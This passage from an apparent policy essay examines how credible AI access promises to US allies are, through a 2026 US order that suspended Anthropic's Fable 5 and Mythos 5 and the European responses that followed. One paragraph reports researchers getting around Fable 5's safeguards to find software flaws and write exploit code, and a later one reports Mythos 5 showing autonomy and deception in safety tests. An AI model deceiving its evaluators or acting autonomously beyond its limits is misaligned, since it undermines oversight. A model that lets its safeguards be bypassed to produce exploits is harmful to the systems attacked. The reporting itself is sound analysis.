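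OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it complies with the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The accord is easier to comply with than Altman's pledge, because it requires an auditor but does not promise that the auditor will see as much of the company as an employee does. The accord also offers nothing to other countries and does not limit the speed of development, so a company could meet every deadline without slowing down.

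### Access that lasted days

The most direct test of a promise of access came in June 2026 and involved Claude Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use such a model to break into computer systems. In April, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had therefore given it only to selected partners, who would use it to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Governments allied with the United States saw that most of the partners were American companies.

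In early June the European Union negotiated access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) says that Glasswing opened to ENISA and NATO on 2 June and gave them Mythos 5. Anthropic says it released that model on 9 June, so on 2 June the Europeans had probably been promised Mythos 5 but did not yet have it. Anthropic's own announcements establish most of the later dates.

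| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations |
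| 30 June | The government lifted its export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned for users worldwide |

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for Americans too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that by several accounts this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

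The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the code. Anthropic then trained a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the government did not publish the order or a rebuttal.

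Anthropic complied while objecting to the order. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. No such process existed for AI models, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why export law is poorly suited to them. The model never leaves its American data centre, and foreign customers only send it questions over the internet. The government could still treat a foreigner's use of the model as an export, even if that person was in California.

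The letter of 26 June exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to Glasswing's international partners. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the end of the order restored Europe's access, but ENISA may have waited longer for it than the American organisations on the list.

ENISA lost its access to Mythos 5 within days of the model's release. Its agreement was with Anthropic, and a stricter contract would not have let Anthropic ignore the American government's order. A company cannot guarantee access that its government can forbid, so only the American government could have made the promise dependable, for instance by agreeing to give allies notice before cutting them off.

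Europeans lost access as a side effect of officials' worries about a flaw in an American product, without the United States turning against its allies. An ally that relies on American AI therefore has to allow for safety scares, court cases and shortages of computing power that have nothing to do with the alliance.

In May, Leicht's *Cut Off* had warned that access would become scarce for three reasons: developers would hold back dangerous models, computing power would run short, and the American government would eventually use access to win concessions. The suspension fits the first reason. There is no public evidence that Washington was seeking concessions from Europe. A developer may also restrict access on its own. According to a headline in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Anthropic has reportedly withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1,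 from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Did the suspension lead others to build their own?

If access promises work like nuclear guarantees, breaking one should push countries to develop their own frontier AI. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions. A manager at the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders were now wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market. But the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists had survived.

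Much of Europe's apparent response to the suspension began before it. The European Commission proposed its next long-term budget, which has more money for technology, in July 2025. It was also already preparing its Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The suspension may have made both easier to defend. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency said it would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier. Those decisions are about data analysis, and neither gives Europe a frontier model.

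The Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence came out in July, soon enough after the suspension that it could have been a response. The plan is meant to improve Europe's ability to test advanced models and to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to them. It was the European measure that followed the suspension most closely, and it was partly an attempt to get a better promise of access, much as South Korea sought a better promise of protection through nuclear consultations in 2023.

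Asian companies were also developing alternatives before the suspension. The Chinese company 360 Security Technology launched a rival to Mythos in late June, too soon after the suspension to have built it in response. Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. The suspension may have won them customers. But a European agency that switched to one would still depend on a foreign supplier, probably one it trusted less.

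Proposals for allies to build their own frontier models go much further. In May, Leicht thought that middle-sized powers could not yet solve the problem this way. He preferred that they offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. A company that broke the deal would lose power to its data centre, and if the US government forced it to break the deal, American companies would lobby to reverse the decision. In June, a US government order took an American company's newest product off the market worldwide. The harm to the company may have helped to shorten the suspension, but it didn't prevent it.

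Leicht has also proposed an allied project to build frontier AI, at a cost of about $500 billion. As insurance, it would cost $100 billion a year over five years. If allies saw a one-in-ten chance of a serious cut-off in any given year, the project would pay for itself only if each cut-off would otherwise cost them at least $1 trillion. If they saw a 50% chance, that threshold would fall to $200 billion. A suspension of less than three weeks did far less damage than that, so the case for the project depends on expecting longer ones, or on AI becoming much more important. The project could also earn money from its models, which would lower the threshold.

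Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make a different case for a multinational partnership, in which countries such as Sweden would pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data. They think access is not enough because a country that only buys models has no say in how developers train and test them. In July Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5, the model Europe had been anxious to use, showed signs of autonomy and deception in cybersecurity tests without specific prompting. The institute said it had never seen these risks so clearly in the real world.

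They acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of the American computing power for AI, and they expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. New techniques let data centres in several countries train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of them on the largest models. They also concede that a partnership would not automatically be more careful than private companies. It would add another developer at the frontier, which a believable access promise is supposed to prevent.

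They had already set out their argument for the partnership in a policy memo, and it would hold even if the United States had never cut anyone off. The same is true of Leicht's warnings, though the suspension gave both a clear example. Neither plan has yet become a funded project. South Korea set up two agencies to look into nuclear weapons within months of learning that American troops would leave. In the six months after the suspension, it led to no comparable decision in Europe to build a frontier model. On the scale that Singh and Way use for nuclear weapons, the proposals would hardly count even as exploration, because no government has adopted them.

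Members of a partnership would also have to rely on promises. If each government held a copy of the finished model, no partner could take that version away. But they would need one another's data centres to train the next model, and any large member could leave or refuse to take part.
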